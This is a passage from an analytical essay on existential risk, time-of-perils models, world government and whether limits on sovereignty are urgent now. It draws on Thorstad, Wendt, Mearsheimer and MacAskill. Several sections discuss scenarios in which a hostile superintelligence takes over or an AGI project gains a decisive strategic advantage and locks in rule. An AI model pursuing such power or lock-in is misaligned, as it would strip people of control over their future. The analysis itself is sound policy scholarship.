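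Settling other planets would help against asteroids, since two planets are very unlikely to be hit in quick succession. But Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand from all natural causes combined, compared with one in six overall. Thorstad doubts that a few colonies on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth. Both papers leave open whether AI could itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

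### Temporary, lasting and delayed limits

Thorstad briefly considers the possibility that states might found institutions to prevent existential catastrophe, and that these might last several centuries. If risk is otherwise constant, an institution that removed all risk for *N* centuries would add only *N* times *v*. A permanent cut can add more, because lowering the risk by a fraction *f* in every century is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20 percent, a permanent cut of one tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and one of nine tenths is worth 45 centuries.

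Suppose, for illustration, that existential risk is a constant 20 percent per century and that an agreement to limit states' freedom would halve it. The agreement might last one century, ten centuries or forever, and states might adopt it now or a century from now.

| Agreement | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4*v* | – |
| Starts now, lasts one century | 4.5*v* | 0.5*v* |
| Starts now, lasts ten centuries | 7.3*v* | 3.3*v* |
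| Starts now, lasts for ever | 9*v* | 5*v* |
| Certain to start in a century, then lasts for ever | 8*v* | 4*v* |
| Has a 10 percent chance of starting in a century, then lasts for ever | 4.4*v* | 0.4*v* |

The loss from delay depends on two probabilities. The first is humanity's 80 percent chance of surviving the century without the agreement. The second, *q*, is the chance that states can still adopt it if humanity survives. A permanent agreement adopted then would add 5*v*, so the expected gain from waiting, as calculated today, is 0.8 × *q* × 5*v*, or 4*qv*. Delay therefore reduces the gain by a fifth if *q* is 1 and by 92 percent if *q* is 0.1.

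Waiting a century to adopt a permanent limit loses a fraction 1 − *q*(1 − *r*) of the gain, where *r* is the existential risk during the delay and *q* is the chance that the opportunity is still open afterward. This fraction is the same however much the limit would reduce the risk. If the risk during the delay is 1 percent and the opportunity stays open, waiting loses 1 percent of the gain. A period is therefore critical only if the risk during the delay is high or the opportunity is closing.

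Over shorter delays, the shrinking chance of agreement is likely to matter more than the risk of catastrophe during the delay. If a risk of 20 percent per century is spread evenly over the years, a ten-year delay reduces the expected gain by only about 2 percent. If the chance of agreement also falls by half in those ten years, the total reduction is 51 percent. But if most of the century's risk falls in the next decade, waiting ten years reduces the gain nearly as much as waiting a hundred.

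Durability matters more than speed alone. A permanent agreement that is certain to arrive a century late is worth eight times as much as a one-century agreement adopted now. If its arrival is uncertain, it is still the better choice unless *q* is below one in eight. *How bad would human extinction be?*, a report by the research organization Rethink Priorities, extends Ord's model and also finds that the value of reducing risk depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts. According to the report, a reduction must be fairly persistent to have great value, and such persistence may be implausible. Extra persistence also brings diminishing returns. In the table, a ten-century agreement achieves about two thirds of what a permanent one would, because by then humanity has probably either died out or already enjoyed much of the benefit.

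States can sometimes adopt a quick agreement first and a durable one later. A one-century agreement is worth 0.5*v* by itself, but 1*v* if a permanent one is certain to follow, because humanity is then more likely to survive to adopt the permanent one. This is a good argument for stopgaps, but a stopgap might also use up political will or persuade governments that they have solved the problem. If it lowered the chance of a permanent agreement from 80 to 60 percent, its expected gain would be zero.

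In a time of perils, an agreement only has to last as long as the danger, because the safe future that follows makes the gain permanent. Suppose the 20 percent risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent whatever states do. An agreement that halved the risk for those two centuries and then ended would add about 1,700*v*. If it covered only one of the two centuries, it would add about 800*v*. Waiting a century would therefore lose more than half the gain, even if states were certain to agree then. Premise 3, that the gains would last, can be true of temporary limits, but only if something else brings the risk down and keeps it down.

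Humanity may also face more than one such period. Rethink Priorities considers a series of "great filters", times of unusually high risk separated by safer ones, and treats the single time of perils as a special case. If humanity faced ten later periods, each with a 20 percent chance of extinction, it would have an 11 percent chance of surviving them all. An institution that dissolved after humanity survived the first period would have to be replaced when the next danger appeared.

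### Small chances of a very long future

Thorstad calls the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive. Chappell (2025) answers in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, so the hypothesis does not have to be probable.

The table for the time of perils illustrates this. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident that risk will stay at 20 percent per century. If they are right, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v*. They assign the other 1 percent to a time of perils that lasts two centuries, after which risk falls to 0.01 percent per century. In that scenario, the same cut is worth 160*v*. The average is about 1.7*v*, and 94 percent of it comes from the unlikely scenario. If the later risk were one in a million per century, the average would be about 160*v*.

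The large numbers come from a future in which the risk is high now and low later. Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk would not produce them. If *r* were equally likely to be 20 percent in every century or 0.1 percent in every century, the future would be worth about 500*v* on average. But cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still be worth 0.1*v*, because it is worth that much whatever the value of *r*.

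Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on the blog Reflective Altruism. The versions of the hypothesis that produce enormous values require risk to be 10 to 20 percent this century, to fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and then to stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad sees no reason to assume that the probability of all this is anywhere near 1 percent. Anyone can invent a future with huge stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone must listen to Christmas songs forever. Most such stories must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another, so a probability of 1 percent needs an argument.

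Thorstad adds that each further appeal to a small chance lowers the expected value again. A defender may appeal to a 1 percent chance that the time of perils is real, then to a 1 percent chance that the future population is vast, and then to a 1 percent chance that the right moral theory gives weight to such things. If these chances are independent, together they reduce the expected value by a factor of a million.

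In a comment on the post, Chappell objected that Thorstad treats one set of starting probabilities as the default and asks everyone else to justify theirs. People insure their homes against fires they do not expect, and reasonable people can disagree about which futures are too implausible to count. That is fair, but it does not settle how large the probability is, and the whole calculation depends on that.

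David Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities examines a version of the hypothesis in which AI that shares human aims ends the danger for good and creates a vast and valuable future. Bernard lists 18 premises that this version may need, including that such AI can deal with all the other existential risks, that it keeps its aims indefinitely and that no bad actor ever controls it. If each premise had an independent 75 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be 0.56 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 0.00038 percent. Bernard warns that these numbers are only illustrative, since some premises may be unnecessary and others tend to be true together. For instance, an AI able to prevent pandemics is more likely to be able to stop a hostile AI.

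Less extreme versions are easier to believe. If the peril lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 percent, the same small cut in risk is worth 16*v*. Someone who thought this 10 percent likely, and otherwise expected constant risk, would value the cut at about 1.7*v*, the same as in the calculation with a 1 percent chance. That may justify considerable effort, but it is far below the astronomical figures.

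### Whether every century is worth the same

Assuming that every century has the same value is a simplification. Later centuries may hold more people with longer and better lives, and Thorstad tests several patterns of growth. If the value of a century rises in proportion to its number, so that the tenth century from now is worth 10*v*, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. At a risk of 20 percent, a cut of one tenth is then worth 0.5*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if value is constant. The same cut is worth 4.5*v* if value rises with the square of the number, and 60.5*v* if it rises with the cube, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction.

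Growth in the value of future centuries adds much more to the value of reducing risk when risk is low. At a risk of 0.2 percent per century, the same cut is worth 50*v* if value grows in proportion to time, and almost 50,000*v* if it grows with the square of time. Thorstad also doubts that rapid growth will continue for long, because leading demographic models project a shrinking population and a person a million times richer than another is not a million times better off.

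Growth makes an agreement's permanence matter more relative to its start date. With proportional growth and a 20 percent risk per century, an agreement that halves the risk for this century alone adds 2.5*v*. A permanent agreement adds 70*v* if it starts now and 60*v* if it is certain to start in a century. Waiting therefore loses a seventh of the gain, compared with a fifth without growth. The late permanent agreement is worth 24 times as much as the temporary one, compared with eight times without growth.

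The assumption also leaves out how limits might affect the quality of life. If a permanent agreement halved the risk but made every century 10 percent worse, through surveillance or bad government, the future would be worth 8.1*v* instead of 9*v*, and the agreement would still be well worth having. If it made every century more than about 56 percent worse, the future would be worth less than with no agreement.

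## Whether a political order above states would end the danger

Temporary limits can have permanent effects only if something else later keeps the risk down. Jebari and Adler think political unity would do this. They argue that, unless humanity dies out first, states will probably unite under a world system of governance, and that extinction risk would then stay much lower for a long time.

### How unity would lower the risk

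Jebari and Adler expect such a system, whether a union of states or a world state, to lower extinction risk in three ways.

A political order above states would make war between great powers rarer. Only a very large nuclear exchange could cause a nuclear winter severe enough to threaten extinction, and only great powers seem likely to fight one. Even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, would probably be too small to threaten extinction.

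A political order above states would also reduce security competition, the struggle between powerful states through arms races, proxy wars, embargoes and coups. Such competition can be dangerous even without war. The Soviet Union's bioweapons program could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores.

Finally, governments would find it easier to act together. During the Covid-19 pandemic, countries hoarded protective equipment, and some spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. A world system could tax or sanction states that refused to contribute to common safety. It could also build trust, which matters when a protective technology could also be used as a weapon. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that, without global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction.

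| Hazard | Less great-power war | Less security competition | More cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Fewer occasions for a large exchange | Weaker arms races | – |
| Bioweapons | Less reason to use them | Less reason to build them | Stronger global rules |
| AI | – | Less pressure to race | Stronger global rules |
| Pandemics | – | Fewer local conflicts that spread disease | Less hoarding and disinformation |
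| Severe warming | – | – | Shared cuts in emissions |
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | – | – | A joint response |

A world system of governance would reduce the danger partly by definition, since an arrangement that failed to make war less likely or cooperation easier would not count as one. The open questions are whether states will create anything that meets the definition, whether it would last, and how much of the total risk comes from relations between states.

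A loose union might prevent war as well as a world state would, since France and Germany both have armies but no longer prepare to fight each other. But a voluntary union may lack the power to close a laboratory against the will of that country's government.

### Twenty times the incentive

*High risk, low reward* considers unity only briefly. A world government would care about more people than a national government does, but Thorstad writes that many countries already have at least 5 percent of the world's people and two have over 15 percent. A world government would have at most 20 times as many constituents as these countries do, so reducing existential risk would be at most 20 times as important to its leaders. He finds this far too little to produce the enormous fall in risk that a time of perils requires.

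Jebari and Adler restate the objection with 4.2 percent for the United States and 17 percent for China, which gives factors of about 24 and 6. (Only China and India actually exceed 5 percent, but this hardly affects the argument.)

A twentyfold greater incentive can determine whether a program gets funded at all. In the earlier example of a program to detect pathogens, none of the twenty countries would pay for it alone, but a world authority would receive all the benefits and should fund the whole program.

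Jebari and Adler reply that unity would change how states interact, even if nobody cared more about humanity. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports them. In the model, the risk would fall to zero if a common authority made the teams indifferent to which of them won, even though each team would fear a disaster only as much as before.

This answers the claim that incentives are all that matters, but it doesn't show that the total risk would fall far enough. Suppose existential risk is 20 percent per century, and three quarters of it comes from rivalry and poor cooperation between states. If uniting states removed all of that, 5 percent per century would remain. Humanity's chance of lasting a thousand years would rise from 11 to 60 percent, which is a huge improvement but would not end the danger. Uniting states could bring the risk down to 0.01 percent per century only if relations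 between them accounted for 99.95 percent of the original risk.

Jebari and Adler accept that some risk would remain after unification. They conclude that humanity could probably survive the centuries, and perhaps millennia, that followed, but they leave open whether it would last a billion years.

### Dangers that would remain

Some of the remaining risk would come from the new order's own programs. A world authority would presumably still run laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and a virus could escape from one of them even without rivalry between states.

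A single authority would help with errors of judgment. In the earlier example of 20 governments considering a deadly experiment, replacing them with one equally reliable authority would cut the chance of a wrong approval from 64 percent to 5 percent. But if that authority faced 20 such decisions over the years, its chance of wrongly approving at least one would also reach 64 percent.

Some individuals would still want to destroy civilization, so the authority would need effective policing. Better cooperation might help people survive a supervolcanic eruption but could not prevent one. War could also return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the fear that resistance to a tyrannical world government would cause endless civil wars. If the former states had kept their armies, such wars could be as destructive as those the order was meant to prevent.

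### Wendt's inevitable world state

States might unite without any special effort to limit their sovereignty. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, predicts a world state with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. States could keep control of their culture, local politics and economies, and even their armies, as long as a common authority made binding decisions about force. Wendt thinks a completed European Union, extended worldwide, would qualify.

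Part of the argument is that states without a common authority compete to arm themselves and copy whatever works, so war becomes more destructive. Hobbes thought individuals should accept a government because even the weak can kill the strong, and nuclear missiles now make states vulnerable in a similar way. But Wendt doubts that this alone would produce a world state. Nuclear powers can deter one another and may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. They may also not trust one another enough to found a common authority, even if all would be better off under it.

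So Wendt adds a motive from the philosopher Hegel, the desire for recognition. To recognize people is to accept that their standing limits what one may do to them. Wendt argues that people want this as much as they want security, and will sometimes die for it. An order that denies recognition to some of its members is unstable, because they will resist and suppressing them takes a lot of resources. It doesn't fully satisfy the rulers either, since recognition means little to them when it comes from people they despise.

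These pressures push the world through five stages:

1. States recognize no rights in one another and may conquer their neighbors.
2. They recognize one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle disputes peacefully but have no duty to help a victim of aggression.
4. They defend one another, but any of them may leave and rearm.
5. A world state makes their obligations enforceable.

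The great powers are the main obstacle to the last step, because they have the most to lose. Wendt expects smaller states to form new great powers and destructive weapons to spread, until the existing great powers find a common authority safer than acting alone. His argument doesn't depend on a date, but he guesses that a world state will emerge in 100 to 200 years. In an earlier draft of *Why a World State is Inevitable*, he said within 100.

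As historical evidence, Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago, most of them tribes, compared with fewer than 200 states now. He also cites European integration and the great powers' increasing tendency to seek United Nations authorization before using force. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which had no such authorization, makes this last trend look weaker.

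It is hard to say what could refute Wendt's theory. The number of states has risen since 1945, but he counts this in his favor because, he argues, colonized peoples had to win recognition before they could accept a larger union. He thinks even an Axis victory in the Second World War would only have delayed a world state, because the conquered peoples would have either broken away or gained recognition within it. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called him "somewhat of an outlier" among theorists.

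The process Wendt describes relies on war becoming more destructive and on dangerous weapons spreading, and he suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war might help to unite the world. But such a process could kill everyone before it was complete.

### Trade, institutions and democracy

Liberal theorists of international relations describe a gentler route. In Jebari and Adler's summary, trade makes war more expensive and creates demand for common rules and ways to settle disputes. International institutions make agreements easier to negotiate and monitor. Democracies rarely fight one another, so the spread of democracy should let states disarm and cooperate. The result would be a closely integrated union of states modeled on the European Union, which began when France, West Germany and four other countries pooled their coal and steel, partly to make another war impossible.

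Jebari and Adler point out that trade grew from about 25 percent of world GDP in 1972 to about 63 percent in 2022, while international institutions multiplied. They infer that if a world system is coming at all, it should arrive within a few centuries rather than a few millennia. But fifty years is a short record for predicting several centuries, and trade can grow without uniting rivals, as Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another before going to war in 1914.

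Wendt adds that liberal progress is conditional, since it continues only while states uphold institutions, deepen their trade or become more democratic.

### Mearsheimer's denial

The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks great powers cannot escape their rivalry. No higher authority protects them, and they cannot be sure of one another's intentions, so they seek power to survive. They use institutions to pursue their own interests and will not submit to any that serve a rival.

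Mearsheimer also thinks conquest is very unlikely to unite the world, because oceans make distant great powers so hard to subdue. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, notes that the theory makes one exception for a state with "clear-cut nuclear superiority", which might dominate the world because it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation.

Mearsheimer's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) looks fifty years ahead. According to a summary in the magazine India's World, he expects the United States, China and Russia to remain great powers, with India the only country that might join them. American engagement helped China grow rich through trade, but China used its wealth to build military power and did not become a liberal democracy. Mearsheimer now sees China and the United States building competing orders, and institutions that include all three great powers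 becoming harder to run.

Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, drones and cyberattacks let states project power much farther than the British Empire could. But striking a distant country is easier than governing it, and the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter conquest even if there were no oceans. They leave Mearsheimer's doubts about institutions to his liberal critics, although these doubts matter most for limits that depend on states' voluntary agreement. Keohane and Martin (1995) ask why major states invest in institutions if institutions hardly matter. Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers are ideologically hostile to realism, but this does not explain why other governments also invest in institutions.

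His pessimism also goes further than his premises support. Snyder observes that Kenneth Waltz starts from much the same assumptions but concludes that states can be content with enough power to feel secure. Such states might accept mutual limits that left each of them secure, even if they did not form a world government.

Mearsheimer also argues that peoples disagree too deeply about the good life to share a global state. Thompson (2019), in *Justice, Realism, and the Global State*, answers that liberal states already govern citizens who disagree about the good life. He also cites Britain's difficulty in leaving the European Union as evidence of how closely EU members had combined. Britain did leave in January 2020, however, so those ties were not permanent.

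### What early limits would add

Even if a lasting order is coming anyway, early limits can affect whether humanity survives to see it. Suppose existential risk is 20 percent per century until the order arrives and very low afterward. If the order arrives in 200 years, humanity has a 64 percent chance of reaching it. Limits that brought it forward by a century would raise that chance to 80 percent. Limits that halved the risk without bringing the order forward would raise it to 81 percent. If the initial risk were 2 percent per century, bringing the order forward by a century would raise the chance only from 96 to 98 percent.

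Early limits might also delay unity. In Wendt's theory, fear of war helps push states to unite, so a treaty that made their nuclear standoff safer could leave them content to stay separate. If limits halved the risk but doubled the wait to four centuries, the chance of reaching a political order above states would be 66 percent, barely higher than with no limits.

If Mearsheimer is right, no world order will form to replace temporary limits. Limits that states deliberately adopt and maintain may then be the only political route to lasting safety. But the rivalry that prevents unity would also make states reluctant to accept limits and quick to abandon them.

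The argument for a critical period is therefore strongest if unity is possible but not inevitable. Keohane holds that institutions are harder to create than to maintain, so states tend to keep the ones they have. An institution founded during a brief period of agreement might survive long after states would no longer agree to create it.

### How long the order would last

Jean-Jacques Rousseau believed that a European federation that existed for even one day would last forever, because its members would see how much they gained from it. But he expected that only a revolution could establish it, and feared that the revolution might immediately do more harm than the federation would prevent for ages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach. He warned that a universal monarchy would become a despotism and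 then collapse into anarchy.

Wendt thinks a world state could stop its members from seceding, but he does not think force alone would hold it together, because groups change and may come to demand new forms of recognition. It would have to treat its members as equals, since an empire that did not would eventually break up. He also accepts that an outside shock could destroy even a well-founded world state.

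Jebari and Adler defend the order's stability mainly by citing theorists who expect it, which is weak evidence because no such order has ever existed. One of these theorists, Daniel Deudney, prefers shared control of weapons to a world state. He expects stability only while no political power exists beyond Earth. Colonies on other planets might protect humanity from asteroids but bring back the rivalry that unity had ended.

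Even a small risk of collapse would greatly reduce the value of the future. Suppose the order reduced existential risk to 0.1 percent per century. In Thorstad's simplest model, the future would be worth 999 centuries like the present one if the order never collapsed. If the order had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each century, and a collapse permanently returned the risk to 20 percent, the future would be worth about 95 centuries. With a 10 percent chance, it would be worth about 14. States might rebuild the order after a collapse, but in the meantime they would still know how to make the weapons.

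## Whether the present is a critical period

Political orders have so far collapsed or changed beyond recognition within a few centuries. If that pattern continues, limits adopted this decade will also fade.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, thinks history's unpredictability could end within our lifetimes. His paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles in one slot. Rulers have never been able to lock in the future, because they die, cannot choose their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. MacAskill expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, to remove all three obstacles.

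A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and military robots, and store copies in several places. Officials could keep its interpretation from drifting by reloading the original to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rivals could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. Limits on sovereignty could then last far longer than any treaty has.

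Other technologies could have similar effects. MacAskill writes that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Most new minds may be AIs whose preferences somebody chooses, and a dictator who had them designed to be loyal would not need to spy on them. A ruler of the whole world would also face no foreign competitors who could force a change of course. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first groups to claim them could keep them indefinitely.

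MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If three equally important coin tosses decided how good the future is, seeing the first would remove a third of the variance.

The figure is a bold personal judgment. If this century is expected to settle a third of the matter, at most two later centuries can be expected to settle as much. Humanity may have thousands of centuries ahead, so the present one would be extraordinary. The estimate also doesn't show how much of that third governments could influence, since luck could decide much of it.

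### Terms that extend themselves

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that, once reached, persists indefinitely or for an extremely long time. Rulers could achieve it without having the means to rule forever at the outset. In MacAskill's example of what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty.

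If a regime's first term lasted ten years and each later term were twice as long as the one before, ten terms would last 10,230 years. With a 10 percent chance of losing power in each term, the regime would have a 35 percent chance of lasting that long. If that chance of losing power instead started at 10 percent and halved with each new term, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. Longer terms would not help, however, if each extra decade brought its own chance of revolt. Many past rulers tried to extend their power and failed, and MacAskill's case depends on new technology making regimes less likely to lose power in later terms.

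If he is right, the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. Short-lived limits could also have lasting effects. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that a leading country might start toward "viatopia", a society on track to a near-best future, by pausing advanced AI development for one month. Its leaders could then decide that they needed another month, and then several more.

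One commenter on the post warned that people who fear a long pause would resist a short one for this reason. Another pointed out that a power-hungry regime has the same motive to stay in power each term, whereas a pause continues only if its supporters keep concluding that they need more time. A temporary agreement is therefore less likely than a dictatorship to perpetuate itself.

### The first AI project as a world government

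In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in fact, even if no state had agreed to create one. Their argument assumes that the project can make AGI do what it wants, and then runs as follows:

1. The project decides whom or what its AGI will obey. The simplest choice is to give its own governing board the final say, which leaves the board in control of the AGI and of the systems built after it.
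2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, soon follows. This is an "intelligence explosion".
3. Superintelligence gives the project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. The project might automate over 99 percent of the economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
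4. The project decides what happens next. It could hand power back, but nobody could make it do so.

The size of the lead depends on how fast AI improves, how far it improves before progress slows, and how concentrated the progress is. Progress is concentrated if the project can manage without outsiders, such as foreign chip suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar think nobody can yet rule out progress that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

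Others might stop the project in time. A government could seize control of a private company on its territory. Foreign governments could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until the leading country shared its AI. These threats would be less effective against a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain.

Because the project might end up governing everyone, MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer governments to run it rather than a company, and several governments rather than one. They favor a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes, so that no member could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. In their view, the arrangement should be explicitly interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organization Intelsat did. Countries outside the coalition should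 also receive major benefits and credible reassurance that it will not violate their sovereignty later. MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views weakly, and consider only what would be more desirable in this scenario.

Their case for leaving out non-democracies is open to dispute. They point out that replacing one ruler with a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while including all eight billion adds comparatively little. But counting this way makes most of humanity a small addition. Billions of people would have no vote in what might become their government and would have to rely on a promise from the coalition.

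### Sovereignty lost to a rival

If MacAskill and Hadshar are right, a government that rejects limits may lose everything to whoever builds AGI first. Governments that reject limits usually assume that they will keep their sovereignty by doing so.

Suppose a government values full sovereignty at 1, sovereignty under agreed limits at 0.9, and domination by a rival at 0. If it thinks a rival has a 30 percent chance of dominating it, refusing limits has an expected value of 0.7. Limits that eliminated the risk of domination would be worth accepting if that risk was above 10 percent, while limits that only halved it would be worth accepting if it was above about 18 percent.

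The country that expects to win the race to superintelligence has the least to fear from refusing an agreement, and no agreement can work without it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests making a deal before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. Each might value a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources more than a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one side had superintelligence, it would no longer have a reason to make that deal.

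An agreement between rivals is a good example of an opportunity that closes, because once they know who will win, the winner has no motive to agree. But the loser would need a way to hold the winner to its promise. A treaty enforced by AI might provide one, although the methods for verifying such a treaty may not exist until one of the rivals has already won.

Fear of a rival's AGI could also make agreement harder. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that countries outside the project might steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack its facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race would seriously endanger American security if states entered it believing, even wrongly, that the winner would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

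### Whether a lead would last

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether a country could come to dominate the world economy without force. If AGI lets economies turn output into more workers, who then produce more output, larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones. But countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. The United States now produces about a quarter. Davidson finds it plausible that its lead in AI could take it past half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

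Davidson sees the spread of technology as the main obstacle. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers and factories abroad. For example, it might teach German workers to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. To stay ahead, the US government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

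A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that spying and copying happen at a human pace. If the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, a secret that took a year to leak would be out of date by a century of normal progress. The spread of technology is therefore a good reason to expect rivals to catch up if AI speeds up research moderately, but a weak one if AI speeds it up a hundredfold.

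In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies. The leader starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware, and this head start lasts between three months and two years. Afterward, the gaps shrink as the follower copies and invests, or grow as the leader's AI improves itself and the leader spends its profits on more chips.

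In about 20 percent of 4,000 simulations, the two economies tended back toward equality. In about half, the leader was 100 times richer than the other within twenty years, and 96 percent of those cases included self-reinforcing AI progress. Sytsma drew the model's settings from deliberately wide ranges, some with no historical basis, so these shares are not probabilities. The simulations show, however, that the outcome depends mainly on whether AI progress reinforces itself.

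Sytsma then simulated the follower trying to hold back the leader once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package, which included tight controls on advanced chips, prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress. In cases with such progress, the same package worked only 11.5 percent of the time, or about 25 percent if the follower acted early. This supports the idea that delay can make such measures less likely to work. But the simulated measures are ones that one rival imposes on another, and an agreement the leader consents to might work better or might never happen.

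### The odds against the present

MacAskill (2020) had earlier argued in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that people alive today are unlikely to be living at the most influential time in history. The title's phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later.

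MacAskill's main objection is statistical. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that someone picked at random is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that second figure to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely to appear if the person were among the most influential than if they were not. The equivalent factor for a randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance is about three. He concludes that anyone who seems to be living at the hinge of history is more likely to have made a mistake.

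Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that this calculation assumes humanity will survive, whereas Parfit thought the present important partly because humanity might not. In MacAskill's version, people who knew they lived at the hinge of history would have no reason to worry about imminent extinction, because a vast future would be guaranteed.

Allowing for extinction greatly raises the odds. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. A randomly chosen member of that generation would have a one in 7,700 chance of being among its million most influential people. Multiplying that by 10 percent gives a chance of at least one in 77,000, which is over ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure. Raising it to one in ten would still take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600, so Mogensen's reply makes the claim much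 easier to support but does not make it probable.

Premise 2 is also a weaker claim than the one MacAskill attacks, because the relevant alternatives are only the other times when states could adopt the same limits. If those are the next ten centuries, each has a one in ten chance of being the most influential before considering the evidence. To raise a century's chance to 50 percent, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely if that century is the most influential as if it is not. For a single decade, the initial chance is one in a hundred, and the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely.

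MacAskill discusses the next thousand years and grants that the present is unusual, because humanity lives on one planet and its economy is growing at a rate that cannot continue. If the economy grew 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. But he notes that these facts apply about equally to the next few centuries. They may justify calling the era critical, but they do not distinguish the 2020s or 2030s from other decades in it.

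MacAskill also argues that influence has grown with knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, and would have done better to leave money to people today than to spend it then. People in the future will probably know even more than we do. Mogensen objects that MacAskill never clearly separates spending from investing. For example, MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investing, but seems to count lasting changes in values as spending.

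The distinction matters even more for governments than for donors. At a 5 percent return, a donor's money would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years, but a government has no comparable way to preserve and increase another government's willingness to sign a treaty. Knowledge does accumulate, which is a good reason to delay limits that would be hard to correct, provided that they can still be adopted later.

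### Earlier last chances

People have often believed that their own moment was decisive. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer its neighbors at once. Li Si called it "the one moment in 10,000 ages" and warned that the other lords would recover and unite against Qin if the king waited. Qin conquered them in 221 BC, but its dynasty fell about fifteen years later. Li Si may have been right that conquest would have lasting effects, but later dynasties also had chances to unify China, and they did so repeatedly over the next two thousand years.

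He also worked for the side that would gain from a quick decision. Claims of a last chance deserve more suspicion when the person making them wants others to stop arguing and sign or surrender. In the 1940s, some advocates of international control of atomic weapons made similar claims, and humanity has so far survived without such control.

Humanity's survival does not show that earlier warnings were false, since it may have been luck. A correct prediction of extinction would have left nobody to record it, so the record of past predictions is biased toward false alarms. That record is better evidence about claims that an opportunity would close, because people can check afterward whether the opportunity came back.

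### Whether the critical period comes later

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions whether people should concentrate on the possibility that advanced AI will arrive very soon. It compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value estimates below assume that AI does not take over, and a value of 1 would mean that a near-best future is certain.

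| Estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage (MacAskill) | 90% | 75% | 60% |
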